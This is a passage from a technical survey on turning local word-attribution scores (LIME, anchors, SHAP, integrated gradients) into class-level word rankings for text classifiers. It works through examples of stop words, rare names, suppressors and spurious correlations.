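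Van der Linden and colleagues list the assumptions behind these formulas. For the sum, the assumption is that words that occur more often have a larger effect on the model. For the mean, it is that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, so a word that matters for one class but is irrelevant in texts on other topics gets a low mean. Both formulas also require scores from different texts to be comparable, which is doubtful for LIME because the size of its scores depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the probability being explained.

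### SP-LIME

The square root in the table comes from SP-LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues designed to choose a few texts for a person to read. It first computes an importance for each word:

I(w) = √(Σ |s|)

SP-LIME then looks for the set of texts with the highest coverage, which is the sum of the importance scores I(w) over all the words that appear in at least one of the set's explanations. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME starts with no texts and repeatedly adds the one that raises the coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

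The square root influences which texts SP-LIME picks. Without it, a text explained by "the" would add 18 to the coverage, and a text explained by "taxes" and "Keith" would add only 7.5. With it, they add 4.24 and 3.67. Each word counts only once, so a second text explained by "the" adds nothing. SP-LIME therefore tends to start with texts whose explanations contain many frequent words and cover rarer words later.

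In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, simulated users chose better between two classifiers when they saw LIME explanations of these texts than explanations of random ones. Van der Linden and colleagues object that the experiments did not test the importance formula itself.

### A penalty for words that matter to several classes

Van der Linden and colleagues proposed another correction, which lowers the rank of words whose scores are spread over several classes. Let S_c be the sum of a word's absolute scores in the texts that the model assigns to class c. The word's share for that class is

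p_c = √S_c / Σ √S_k

where the sum runs over all classes k. The entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, is zero if the word scores in only one class and highest if it scores equally in all of them. The word's importance for class c is then

G(w, c) = [1 − (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min)] × √S_c

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

In the example, the stop word "the" has a sum of 9 in each class, so its entropy is at the maximum and its importance is zero. The name "Keith" scores in only one class, so it keeps its importance of 1.22. "Taxes" has sums of 5.4 and 0.6, which puts 90% of its total in the first class. After taking square roots, the shares are 75% and 25%, and the entropy is 81% of the maximum. This penalty reduces the importance of "taxes" from 2.32 to 0.44, well below that of "Keith", which now ranks first.

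The penalty cannot remove a confound that is associated with only one class. In the collection that Wiegand and colleagues examined, "football" occurred mostly in abusive tweets, so a classifier trained on those tweets could easily give the word a low entropy and a high rank.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the three formulas on two neural networks. One classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 groups, with about 75% accuracy. For each formula, they removed words from every text in order of its overall ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing the words that SP-LIME's formula ranked highest lowered the probability hardly more than removing random words. The mean did slightly better than the entropy formula on the reviews,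 and the entropy formula did better on the newsgroups, which had many more classes.

### Counting decisive words

Some methods mark a word as decisive or not in a text, rather than giving it a graded score. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* uses Anchor, which keeps one word in place and randomly replaces others with a language model's suggestions. If the classifier's label stays the same often enough, the word is an anchor for that text.

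For each word and class, let A⁺ be the number of times the word is an anchor and A⁻ the number of times it occurs without being one. SP-LIME's formula becomes √A⁺, and the mean becomes A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻). In the first section's example, "the" was an anchor in 100 of its 10,000 occurrences and "dreadful" in all 40 of its occurrences. "The" scores higher with the square root, while "dreadful" gets the maximum score of 1 with the mean. But a word that occurs only once also gets a mean of 1 if that occurrence is an anchor. The entropy penalty has little effect here because most anchors occur in only one class.

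The paper's own formula treats some anchors as mistakes. It assumes that an anchor is genuine with probability α, and that otherwise the word is a random draw from the words that are not anchors. The estimated probability of the word among the genuine anchors is

q = (1/α) × A⁺/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻/ΣA⁻

where the totals run over all words in the class. With α = 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, this is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the other words. Suppose the class has 10,000 anchors and 400,000 other words. "Dreadful" gets 0.8%, a word that occurs once as an anchor gets 0.02%, and "the" gets −0.5%. A final adjustment removes the negative values without changing the order.

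The formulas ranked words very differently for a classifier that detects spam in toy reviews. For the class of genuine reviews, the top words were "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" under the mean, and "not", "but", "it" and "the" under the square root. The new formula also put "not" and "but" first, followed by "disappointment", "broke" and "small". These reviews often contain complaints, so "not" and "but" may be real evidence.

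The mean did worst in the paper's removal test, although it had beaten the square root in van der Linden and colleagues' test. This is probably because the two tests removed words differently. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words that each text contained, so every text lost some words. The paper's test removed only the top 20 words in the list. When those are words like "tipping" and "mouths", most texts contain none of them and stay the same. The mean can therefore order the words within a text well and still produce a poor short list. People who read a class ranking usually see only the short list, so the paper's test is closer to how they use the ranking.

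### Cut-offs, stop lists and groups of words

One-off words are usually excluded by requiring a word to occur in a minimum number of texts. If the minimum is five speeches, "Keith" is excluded and "taxes" ranks first by mean score. A minimum of three would keep "Keith". Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, set the minimum at 0.01% of the texts, so a word needed to occur in only three of their 26,250 training reviews.

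A cut-off removes the rarest words, but the words just above it take their place at the top of the ranking. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) gives the example of a list of the children's names that best indicated highly educated parents in California. The list included only names used at least ten times, and its top entries included Lucienne, Glynnis and Dov. Monroe and colleagues suspect that most of these names barely passed the threshold. In the speech example, a name with a score of 0.50 in six speeches would pass the five-speech minimum and come first. A cut-off also has no effect on a name that occurs in 200 speeches, or on "the".

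Stop lists delete very common words from the ranking. Monroe and colleagues argue that this is based on a misunderstanding of the problem, since such words rank high because they are frequent, not because of their grammatical role. In US Senate speeches on abortion, a stop list would delete "her", which has obvious political content, and keep "Senate", which is merely common. Deleting stop words from a classifier's ranking can also hide words the classifier relies on. In Kumar and colleagues' native-language task, for example, function words are useful evidence.

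A list of single words may also be too short to describe the model. Jalali and colleagues note that each top word occurs in only a small percentage of texts, and that a reader might need at least the top 100 to cover the data well. They suggest ranking words separately for groups of texts, such as restaurant, hotel and beauty reviews. A word that ranks high for only one group may belong to that group's topic.

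Havaldar and colleagues instead group the words into topics. They multiply each word's combined score by the probability that it belongs to a topic, then add up the results for each topic. For two language models trained to guess whether a blogger was female, the highest-scoring topics included technology and texting. This pattern could be hard to see in a list of thousands of words with small scores. The topic scores ignore signs, so they do not show whether writing about technology made the models more or less likely to guess that a blogger was female.

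### Statistics that use no model

Pointwise mutual information, which Wiegand and colleagues used for abusive tweets, needs only word counts and training labels. Its formula is

PMI(w, c) = log₂[P(w, c)/(P(w)P(c))] = log₂[P(c | w)/P(c)]

where P(c | w) is the share of texts containing the word w that belong to class c. In the speech example, this share is 100% for "Keith", 90% for "taxes" and 50% for "the". Half of all speeches come from the first party, so the PMI values are 1, 0.85 and 0. The statistic has the same weakness as the mean, since a word that occurs only once always gets the highest possible value for its class.

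Monroe and colleagues ranked the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's relative word frequencies from the other's, "to" became the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican. When they used the logarithm of the odds ratio, obscure words ranked highest, including the stems of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". "Bankruptcy" appeared because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy, but this was hardly the main division between the parties.

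Their solution takes account of how uncertain each estimate is. Let y₁ and y₂ be the number of times the two parties use a word, and n₁ and n₂ the total number of words they speak. The log-odds ratio is

δ = log[(y₁ + a)/(n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a)/(n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a)]

Here a is the prior count, the number of imaginary uses added to each party's count of the word, and a₀ is the sum of the prior counts for all words. The prior counts keep the ratio finite when one party never uses a word. The variance of δ is approximately 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a), and dividing δ by its square root gives a z-score.

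Suppose each party speaks 200,000 words, the prior count is 0.5, and no speech uses "taxes" or "Keith" more than once. The log-odds ratios are almost equal, at 2.0 for "taxes" and 1.9 for "Keith". But "Keith" is used only three times, so its z-score is 1.3, compared with 3.0 for "taxes".

On the Senate speeches, this ranking brought out the real disagreement, with Republicans talking about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. Some stop words remained, because even a tiny difference in a very frequent word can be statistically reliable. If the first party said "the" 10,000 times and the second 9,700 times, the word's z-score would be about 2.2, higher than that of "Keith". Monroe and colleagues therefore also tried larger prior counts for words that are common in Senate speech generally, which pulls the estimates for words like "the"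 towards no difference.

These statistics do not depend on a trained classifier. Monroe and colleagues consider that an advantage for studying political language, because party plausibly influences word choice, whereas a classifier predicts party from words. It is a limitation for judging a classifier, but comparing these statistics with attribution scores can still help. If a word has a high attribution score but no association with the label, the score may be noise, or the model may use the word only in combination with others.

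*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* includes a baseline that falls between the two approaches. For each word, it calculates the share of texts containing that word that the model assigns to the class. This orders words as PMI would if the model's predictions were the labels. The paper's anchor formula did better in the removal test, so the word scores contained information that the predictions alone did not.

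### Party language in the Swedish parliament

Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, used a version of the mean to study how a classifier tells Sweden's two main parties apart. Their data came from Swedish parliamentary debates between 1993 and 2018 and included 104,842 speeches by Social Democrats and 62,160 by Moderates, the main centre-right party. They dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words and balanced the number from each party, which left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for the explanations.

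Politicians in a debate often mention their opponents, which makes their own party easy to guess. Saynova and colleagues therefore removed words containing the stems of party names and words that an automatic tagger marked as referring to people on the political spectrum. They acknowledge that some references remained.

They fine-tuned a Swedish version of BERT, a widely used transformer, and it identified the party in 78.4% of the test speeches. Two human annotators identified it in 58% and 56% of a sample of 100 speeches. A logistic regression on single words reached 76.9%, and adding phrases of two or three words did not improve it, so most of the evidence seems to lie in individual words. The regression's weights show which words helped predict the party. These included "unemployed" and "sick" but also the Swedish words for "also" and "in particular".

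To explain BERT, the researchers took LIME's ten highest-scoring words from each correctly classified speech and assigned each word to a party by the sign of its score. They divided each word's total score by the number of times it occurred in the 2,000 speeches, and dropped words that appeared in two speeches or fewer. This left 1,456 words for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats.

A second ranking of the same words was based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of word vectors varies most. The vectors came from a separate model of general Swedish, and one end of this direction contained mostly political terms.

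| Ranking | Moderates | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised LIME score, top five | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency, of peace, able to work | the deliberation, Moderate-led, KD (the Christian Democrats), the tax cuts, the bourgeois parties |
| Normalised LIME score, bottom three | as, one (two forms) | have, of, for |
| PCA, top five | expenditure area, the budget bill, employment tax credit, unemployment insurance, tax increases | the budget bill, labour market policy, a term for the Moderates, youth unemployment, tax cuts |

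The normalised LIME list looks far more sensible than a list of stop words, but three of its top five entries for the Social Democrats refer to other parties. These entries remained after an attempt to remove such references. Finding them through the ranking is useful for anyone checking the data, but their presence also means that the classifier could partly rely on them instead of learning how the parties differ on policy.

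SP-LIME gave a different impression of the same classifier. In the first speech it selected, eight of the ten explanation words were stop words such as "is", "the" and "we". The other two meant "NATO membership" and "the coalition government". The twelfth speech had more political content, including "middle income earners", "deregulations" and "tax cuts". This order is expected because SP-LIME covers the most frequent words first.

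Dividing by the number of occurrences pushes stop words to the bottom of the normalised list even if their small effects add up, so their low rank doesn't show that BERT ignores them. Saynova and colleagues think that BERT probably beat the human annotators by picking up such patterns, and they left a proper test of faithfulness to future work. The PCA ranking is even weaker evidence about BERT, since LIME only supplies the candidate words and another model orders them.

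Saynova and colleagues' final analysis suggests how common the generic words were. For each speech, they added up the PCA positions of its ten explanation words. The total leaned toward the political end in only 211 of the 2,000 speeches. BERT classified 88% of those correctly, compared with 79% of the other 1,789. With this many speeches, a nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't prove that political words make the model more reliable, because speeches with a lot of policy may be easier to classify. The researchers suspect that stop-word patterns are more fragile, because these may come from a few frequent speakers rather than the whole party.

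### Stable keywords for web texts

A word can also rank high because of an accident in training. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, tried to filter out such words by training a classifier many times. They used 38,760 English web texts in eight classes called registers, such as Narrative, Opinion and How-to. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the texts at random, with 67% for training and the rest for validation, and fine-tune XLM-R, a multilingual transformer.
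2. Score the words of the validation texts with integrated gradients, and keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each correctly classified text.
3. Average each word's scores for each class.
4. Repeat the process 100 times, and keep only words selected in more than 60% of the runs and found in more than five texts.

Before averaging, they divided all the scores in a text by the square root of the sum of their squares. This puts texts on a common scale but favours words in short texts. If all the scores in a text were equal, each would become 0.5 in a four-token text and 0.1 in a 100-token text.

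Many of the keywords made sense. "How", "recipe" and "tips" marked How-to texts, and "question" and "forum" marked discussions. The Narrative list included "reuters" and "bundesliga" (Germany's top football league), both selected in all 100 runs, and "kardashians", selected in 76.

*Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022), a fuller version of the study, shows why some filter was necessary. Without one, the ten highest-scoring words for the class Informational description included "lollies", "verdant" and "gerald". Nine of the ten had been selected in only one run out of 100, and the tenth in three. "Abstract", a much more plausible keyword for a class that contains research papers, ranked 45th. To collect 100 stable keywords for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

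The new version raised the threshold to 70%. "Kardashians" disappeared from the top 15 for Narrative, but "bundesliga" now ranked first, and the list also included "reuters" and "zlatan", the first name of the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. All three had been selected in 98% of the runs. No word passed the threshold for the Spoken class, which had few texts and was poorly recognised by the models.

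Rönnqvist and colleagues consider the many names a strength because they make the keywords more specific. Proper nouns made up 13.8% of their keywords, compared with 6.3% for a linear classifier and 1.3% for a TF-IDF ranking. Their scoring method may explain some of this high share. They gave each word the highest score among its pieces, which favours words with many pieces, and then took a mean, which favours rare words. Also, "bundesliga" describes a topic rather than a way of writing, so it could appear as easily in an opinion column or a betting guide as in a match report.

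Repeated training cannot remove such a word if the whole corpus links it to the class. Suppose 300 texts mention the Bundesliga and 95% of them are narratives. A random split puts about 200 of them in the training set, and the share of narratives among those 200 will almost always be between 93% and 97%. All 100 models learn from nearly the same association. If a word appears in only six texts, four of them narratives, the share in a training sample of four can range from 50% to 100%. The filter helps against chance patterns like this. It cannot remove associations that XLM-R learned in pre-training, because every run starts from the same pre-trained network.

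Testing for a confound therefore requires texts in which the link is weaker or absent. For "bundesliga", these could be tutorials and opinion pieces about German football. Wiegand and colleagues used 500 fresh tweets about sport to test "football". A new random split of the old tweets would have had the same bias as the original collection.

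## What mathematical analysis shows about high-scoring words

For a simple classifier, algebra gives the exact score that each method assigns to a word, so researchers can check whether a high score means what readers think it means. This check is harder for a large neural network because nobody knows in advance which words should score highly.

### LIME and linear classifiers

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME does with a linear classifier that reads TF-IDF values. If the classifier has the weight λ for a word, and the word has the TF-IDF value φ in the text, its attribution score is approximately

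1.36 × λ × φ

The product λφ is the word's contribution to the class score, so LIME recovers the true contributions up to a constant. The constant is the same for every word and doesn't affect their ranking within a text. A word with a weight of zero scores close to zero.

The constant exceeds one because the software rescales each text's TF-IDF values so that their squares add up to one. When LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words go up. Without the rescaling, the constant would be exactly one.

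The result assumes that LIME gives all its altered texts equal weight, no matter how many words each is missing, and that it uses a very large number of them. It also assumes that LIME fits the linear model by ordinary least squares, without shrinking the coefficients or limiting the number of words, and that no single word dominates the text's TF-IDF values. Finally, the output must be linear, which is true of a logistic regression's class score but not of the probability that LIME usually explains.

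LIME's default settings give less weight to heavily altered texts, but this made little difference when Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times on a text of 29 distinct words, and the scores closely matched the formula. In another of their experiments, however, the word "came" got a positive score at the default setting and a negative one when the weights fell more quickly. They also proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of altered texts grows. At the default setting, their bound on the number of texts needed contains the factor e¹⁶⁰, so it offers no practical guarantee for the usual 5,000.

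In the first section's table, a word found in every review had a TF-IDF value of zero. LIME's default version of TF-IDF replaces log(N/n) with log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)] + 1, using natural logarithms, so this factor never falls below 1. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, the factor is 1 for "the" if every review contains the word, and 5.5 for "Spielberg" if ten do. A review that contains "the" six times and "Spielberg" once therefore has a slightly higher TF-IDF value for "the". If the two words had equal weights, "the" would also get the higher score.

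Under these assumptions, a stop word at the top of a LIME list does add as much to the class score as its rank suggests, because of its frequency and the weight the classifier gives it. Its high rank is therefore not necessarily an error in LIME. A rare name can rank high even with a modest weight, because one mention of "Spielberg" counts as much as five or six of "the". The rescaling also favours words in short texts, as does the normalisation that Rönnqvist and colleagues used.

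Mardaoui and Garreau also analysed simple rules, such as one that returns 1 if a review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, their formulas give "food" a score of about 0.7, the other two about 0.2 each, and the remaining words almost 0. This makes sense because "food" is enough by itself, while the other two work only as a pair. Mardaoui and Garreau did not extend the analysis to neural networks.

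### Suppressors

LIME can report a classifier's weights correctly and still mislead a reader, because a large weight doesn't imply any link between the word and the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that the model should predict, and d is noise that is independent of s. Subtracting the second feature from the first gives

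x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

The weights (1, −1) therefore recover the signal perfectly. The two weights are equal in size, although x₂ by itself carries no information about s. If s and d have the same variance, x₁ alone accounts for half the variance of s, and x₁ and x₂ together account for all of it.

A feature like x₂ is a suppressor: it has no association with the label, but the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Its weight can be larger in magnitude than the other feature's. If x₁ were s + 3d, for example, recovering s would take a weight of 1 on x₁ and −3 on x₂.

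The same thing can happen with words. Suppose reviewers use frightening words such as "nightmare" and "gruesome" both to condemn bad films and to describe the plots of horror films. An invented collection of 1,000 reviews contains four groups:

| Review | Number | Contains "horror" | Frightening words | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, other film | 400 | no | 0 | +1 |
| Unfavourable, other film | 400 | no | 2 | −1 |
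| Favourable, horror film | 100 | yes | 2 | +1 |
| Unfavourable, horror film | 100 | yes | 4 | −1 |

The scores in the last column come from a linear classifier that starts at 1, subtracts 1 for each frightening word and adds 2 for "horror". It classifies every review correctly. Half the reviews with "horror" are favourable, as are half of those without it, so the word's pointwise mutual information with praise is zero. Yet "horror" has the largest weight in the classifier, because it cancels the 2 points subtracted for the two frightening words that come with the genre.

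Removing "horror" from the classifier would create a bias against horror films where none existed, even though the word's place at the top of the list for favourable reviews might suggest a bias towards them. The best classifier that uses only the frightening words would call a review unfavourable if it contained two or more of them. It would get all 100 favourable reviews of horror films wrong, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) draws the same general distinction between a confound, which can make a model fail on new data, and a suppressor, which often improves its performance.

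*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that many common methods give a suppressor. It uses a slightly more general model, with separate but correlated noise in the two features. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

SHAP does so whether or not it preserves the correlations between features. For a favourable review of a horror film in the invented collection, it gives "horror" +1.6 and the frightening words −0.6 when it breaks the correlations, and +0.8 and +0.2 when it preserves them. Removal tests don't expose the problem. Wilming and colleagues showed that removing a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so its high score would pass such a test.

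Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, the output is s, which is independent of x₂, so the covariance is zero. The covariance is also zero for "horror", since positive and negative class scores are equally common with and without it. Gjølbye and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear models by calculating the covariance over training examples close to the input being explained. They use the model's output instead of the label because covariance with the label would describe the task, not the model.

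### Whether importance requires an association

Researchers disagree about whether a high score for a suppressor is an error. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that a feature with no statistical relation to the label should not count as important, even if it influences the model. In their example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

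Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property. A method that meets it scores only features associated with the outcome, though it may leave some of those features out. They argue that the usual purposes of explanations depend on this property. Experts can't check a model against their own knowledge if its list of important features may include some that are unrelated to the outcome. A large weight on a protected attribute such as sex doesn't prove that a hiring model discriminates, because the model may be using the attribute to remove differences between the sexes from another feature.

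The opposing view is that a score should reflect only what the model uses. Chen and colleagues consider this the best choice for most explanations of models, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends breaking the correlations to explain a model. By this standard, the high score for "horror" is correct, because deleting the word from a favourable review of a horror film lowers the class score from +1 to −1 and changes the label.

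But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises scores that break correlations because they depend on how the model handles unnatural inputs. Deleting "horror" from an unfavourable review of a horror film leaves four frightening words and no mention of the genre. No review in the collection looks like that, and the altered review's class score of −3 is lower than that of any real review. The paper also cites evidence that someone can manipulate explanations by changing how a model behaves on such inputs.

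Part of the dispute arises because a feature can be changed in two ways. If a reviewer had seen a horror film instead of a comedy and liked it just as much, the review would contain "horror" and two other frightening words, and the class score would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to use a feature. But deleting only "horror" from the review lowers the class score by 2.

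The second kind of change is the relevant one for finding out what a classifier relies on, and the association requirement would hide a word that the classifier needs. The requirement is more useful for interpreting the list afterwards. A high score for "horror" doesn't mean that the classifier favours horror films, and comparing the word with the labels would show that it has no link with praise. Haufe and colleagues accept that people need different answers for different purposes. For example, a developer who wants to discard unused features needs to know every feature that the model uses.

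An association requirement can also reject words that are essential to the label. In a small dataset from Schwartz and Stanovsky, "very good" and "not bad" are favourable, and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each of the four words occurs once in each class, so none is associated with the label on its own, but the two words in each phrase together determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that looking at features one at a time misses such combinations.

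Their solution is to add causal knowledge to Shapley values. In their example, diabetes and a large breakfast both raise a patient's blood glucose. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because the breakfast could explain the reading. With ordinary Shapley values, the breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes, while in the causal version it has no importance. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which can be drawn for three medical variables but is hardly feasible for the vocabulary of film reviews.

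### Words that always occur together

A suppressor has a score without an association. Words that duplicate each other have an association, but the data can't determine their individual scores. Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together in a collection, so that their values x₁ and x₂ both equal x. Their joint contribution is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x

Training can determine only the sum of the weights. If the best sum is 2, then the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) give identical predictions on the collection but very different word lists.

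When two words are exact duplicates, the split of weight between them depends on the training method. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 4 for weights of (2, 0) but only 2 for (1, 1), so it divides the weight equally. The lasso's penalty is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favor either split. When words are strongly correlated but not exact duplicates, the lasso tends to keep a few and drop the others, as Chen and colleagues explain. The elastic net combines the two penalties and spreads the weight more evenly than the lasso.

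Spreading the weight can push a strong shortcut down a ranking. If ten football terms that always occur together share a weight of 2 equally, each gets 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated word with a weight of 0.3. Concentrating the weight on one word can also cause words to drop out of the ranking. If each training run picked one of two interchangeable words at random, each word would appear in about half the runs. The filter that Rönnqvist and colleagues used, which kept words selected in more than 60% of runs, would discard both.

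The choice of scoring method matters as well. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature averages zero and has the value 1 in the input. Scores that break the correlations are always 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have the correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the scores that preserve the correlations are

φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 2 + ρ/2, φ₃ = 3 − ρ/2

As ρ approaches 1, the second and third scores both approach 2.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two calculations agree in general only for independent features, and words in ordinary text are rarely independent.

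According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), sharing credit in this way can reveal hidden dependencies. Training a model that spreads weight across related words may be easier for someone who mainly wants to see the whole group. In Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, an elastic net that took seconds to fit recovered the relevant genes about as well as correlation-preserving scores for a lasso, and those scores took six hours to prepare. Neither approach can show how a classifier would treat "Spielberg" without "Steven", which requires texts containing only one of the two words.

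### The case against every single-word correlation

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* for the broadest definition of a spurious correlation from the first section. In tasks that require language understanding, they treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because context can reverse the word's meaning. They define a competency problem as a task in which each word, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely, so only combinations of words carry information about the label.

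This is a standard for testing whether a machine understands language. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who only wants accurate labels for film reviews can usefully treat "amazing" as evidence of praise.

They model the origin of unwanted correlations as selective rejection. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable texts, but the people collecting the data reject a fraction r of the unfavourable texts that contain it. For every favourable text with the word, 1 − r unfavourable ones remain, so the favourable share is

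1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves it at 67% and only makes the bias easier to detect.

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a z-test. If n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in one class, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

With three equally common classes, p₀ is 1/3. A word seen 1,000 times with a 40% share has a z-score of 0.0667/0.0149, or about 4.5. A word seen 50 times with a 50% share has a z-score of 0.1667/0.0667, or 2.5.

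| Occurrences | Share in the class | Pointwise mutual information | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.26 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.58 | 2.5 |

As with "taxes" and "Keith" in the speech example, pointwise mutual information ranks the rarer word first, and the z-score reverses the order.

Among 28,000 words with no real bias, about 170 would reach a z-score of 2.5 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate of 1% by the number of words tested. For the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which "cat" goes with "contradiction", this puts the cut-off near 5. Neither word in the table would reach that cut-off. With the same shares, the first would need about 1,230 occurrences to reach it and the second about 200.

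As in the Senate speeches, a tiny imbalance is statistically significant if the word is frequent enough. A word that occurs with one label 34% of the time instead of 33.3% passes the cut-off after about 123,000 occurrences. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral class, and "there" had the highest for entailment, the class in which the second sentence follows from the first. So a stop word can have a real but weak association with a label.

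Models seem to learn some of these associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. The average probability the model assigned to a word's associated class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z-scores than for words with low ones. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

### Eisenstein's reply

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether the word is a problem. The paper compares correlation with another criterion, whether changing the word would change the correct label. It uses a toy grammar to show that a word can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

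The grammar produces sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", with a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are favourable and 80% of those about sushi are unfavourable. "Pizza" is then strongly correlated with praise, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the opinion a sentence expresses. This is a classic spurious correlation, and it could easily reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

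For the opposite case, suppose half the favourable sentences and half the unfavourable ones contain a negation. "Delicious" then occurs as often in favourable sentences ("was delicious") as in unfavourable ones ("wasn't delicious"), so it is uncorrelated with the label. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the opinion every time.

Such perfect balance is rare in real language. If 10% of favourable sentences and 30% of unfavourable ones contain a negation, and the two classes are equally common, then 75% of the sentences with a positive adjective are favourable, but only 25% of those with a negated verb are. These correlations arise because people use negation unevenly, not because anyone has introduced a bias. Eisenstein concludes that nearly all words will correlate with the label to some degree, and that only knowledge of the subject can identify the harmful ones. For example,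 the verdict of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are, even if some actors tend to appear in better films.

These examples concern the correct label. A classifier's output may depend on different words, as the invented horror example shows:

| Word | Favourable share | Changing the word changes the correct label | A perfect classifier needs the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 80% | no | no |
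| delicious, with balanced negation | 50% | yes | yes |
| horror, in the invented collection | 50% | no | yes |

A ranking by correlation would put "pizza" first, although it is the only one of the three words that a perfect classifier could ignore.

### The limits of balancing

If unwanted correlations come from the data, an obvious remedy is to balance the dataset so that no word is correlated with a label. Using more annotators can also help by reducing the influence of any one person's habits. This could have made a large difference to the abuse collection in which one account wrote almost all the racist tweets. But as Gardner and colleagues point out, adding annotators can't remove biases that they share.

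Another option is to edit existing texts and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong simplifying assumptions, the practical way to remove the correlations is to make edits that change the label about half the time. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing "film" are favourable, and editors leave that word in place. If every edit reverses the label, 40% of the edited reviews are favourable, so the bias has only changed direction. Reversing the label in half the edits brings the share to 50%.

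Existing datasets fit this pattern. In a set of yes/no questions, 43% of the edits involving a typical word changed the label, and few significant correlations remained in the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals.

Filtering can also help. Gardner and colleagues examined the SNLI examples that another method had classed as ambiguous. This subset had far fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size.

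A model can learn other shortcuts even when every word is perfectly balanced. Every word is balanced in Schwartz and Stanovsky's set of four phrases, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is favourable and "not good" is unfavourable. It would then label "not very good" incorrectly if it relied on "very good". A ranking of single words might not show this, because the contributions of "good" in the two phrases could cancel out.

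Balancing the pairs as well would require adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Likewise, if a dataset of longer texts is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, no pattern remains that could predict a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

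They also doubt that anyone should want to remove every correlation. When context is incomplete, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A reader who sees only the word "good" in a review would reasonably guess that the review is favourable, but a model trained on the four balanced phrases has no basis for that guess.

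## Experiments in which the right answer is known

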